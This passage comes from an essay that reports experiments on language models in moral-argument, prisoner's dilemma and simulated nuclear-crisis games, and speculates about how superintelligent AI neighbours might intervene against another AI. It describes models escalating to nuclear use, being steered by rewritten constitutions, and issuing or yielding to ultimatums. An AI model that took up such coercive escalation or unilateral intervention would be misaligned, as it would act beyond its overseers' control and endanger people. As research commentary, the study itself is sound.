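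Gemini remained easy to steer even after the researcher removed everything about aliens, simulations and the cosmos, leaving mainly an argument for choosing general policies instead of judging each act. It therefore seems to have responded to the form of the argument rather than to the threat of powerful strangers.

Most of these results rest on only three runs each. A model equally likely to choose either of two answers would give the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases, so the result for any one story is weak evidence, although a pattern across all 30 is stronger. Language models wrote the stories, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous tales, so the models under test may have recognised the kind of story and the moral that usually goes with it.

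If these tendencies carried over to the suffering case, a neighbour built like the OpenAI models might be inclined to stop the slaughter lines, while one built like the Anthropic models might worry more about the community's human members. A neighbour built like Gemini might do either, depending on its constitution. Being easy to steer could also make it a poor treaty partner. If a new document can change what an AI is willing to do, its rivals have to worry about who will write the next one, and may try to write it themselves.

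In a related test, two copies of the same model discussed Bostrom's argument for about 20 rounds. Claude 3 Opus drifted into blissful language, noticed this and returned to the analysis, while later models did not drift. Some models objected that talk of a cosmic host could hide the political question of what people want superintelligence to do.

### From these models to superintelligences

In the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, a player that had just been betrayed could always retaliate if the match continued, which is the easiest case for restraint. In the nuclear crises, one side could win outright before the other could respond, and restraint mostly disappeared. This difference fits the earlier calculation about betrayals that can destroy a rival, but the two studies differed in nearly everything else, including the models, the instructions and the number of options.

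No model lost anything lasting in either study. A model that suffered a nuclear defeat started the next game, so the experiments can't show how an AI would behave if it had projects of its own and expected defeat to end them. The models also received their goals from the prompt. The results are therefore useful for predicting systems that people will give orders to, but much less useful for predicting rivals that have held opposed values for a long time. It is also unclear whether present models have values firm enough for such a test, given how inconsistent their preferences are.

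Training on human writing probably also matters. That writing covers the prisoner's dilemma and Cold War strategy at length, and some of it treats small nuclear weapons as usable. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models did not merely repeat their training data, because models presumably trained on the same literature played differently. Still, a superintelligence might find strategies that nobody has written about, including better ways to make peace.

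How a model behaves also does not establish how it ought to behave. Claude's six victories without a deadline do not show that it was entitled to escalate, nor do GPT-5.2's four defeats show that it was wrong to hold back. Behaviour can still affect whether an intervention is justified, because an intervention must have a reasonable chance of working. If the suffering AI reacted to threats as these models did, it would give way to an ultimatum at most about a quarter of the time, so a neighbour should not issue one without a plan for what to do if it fails.

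Neither set of games included anyone like the victims on the slaughter lines. The prisoner's dilemma has only two players, and the crises were about territory, alliances and the survival of governments. A researcher could quite easily add a state that threatens none of its neighbours but tortures its prisoners, and give the other side the same options, from protest to invasion. Running the game again with a paperclip factory in place of the prison would show whether the presence of victims changes what the models do.
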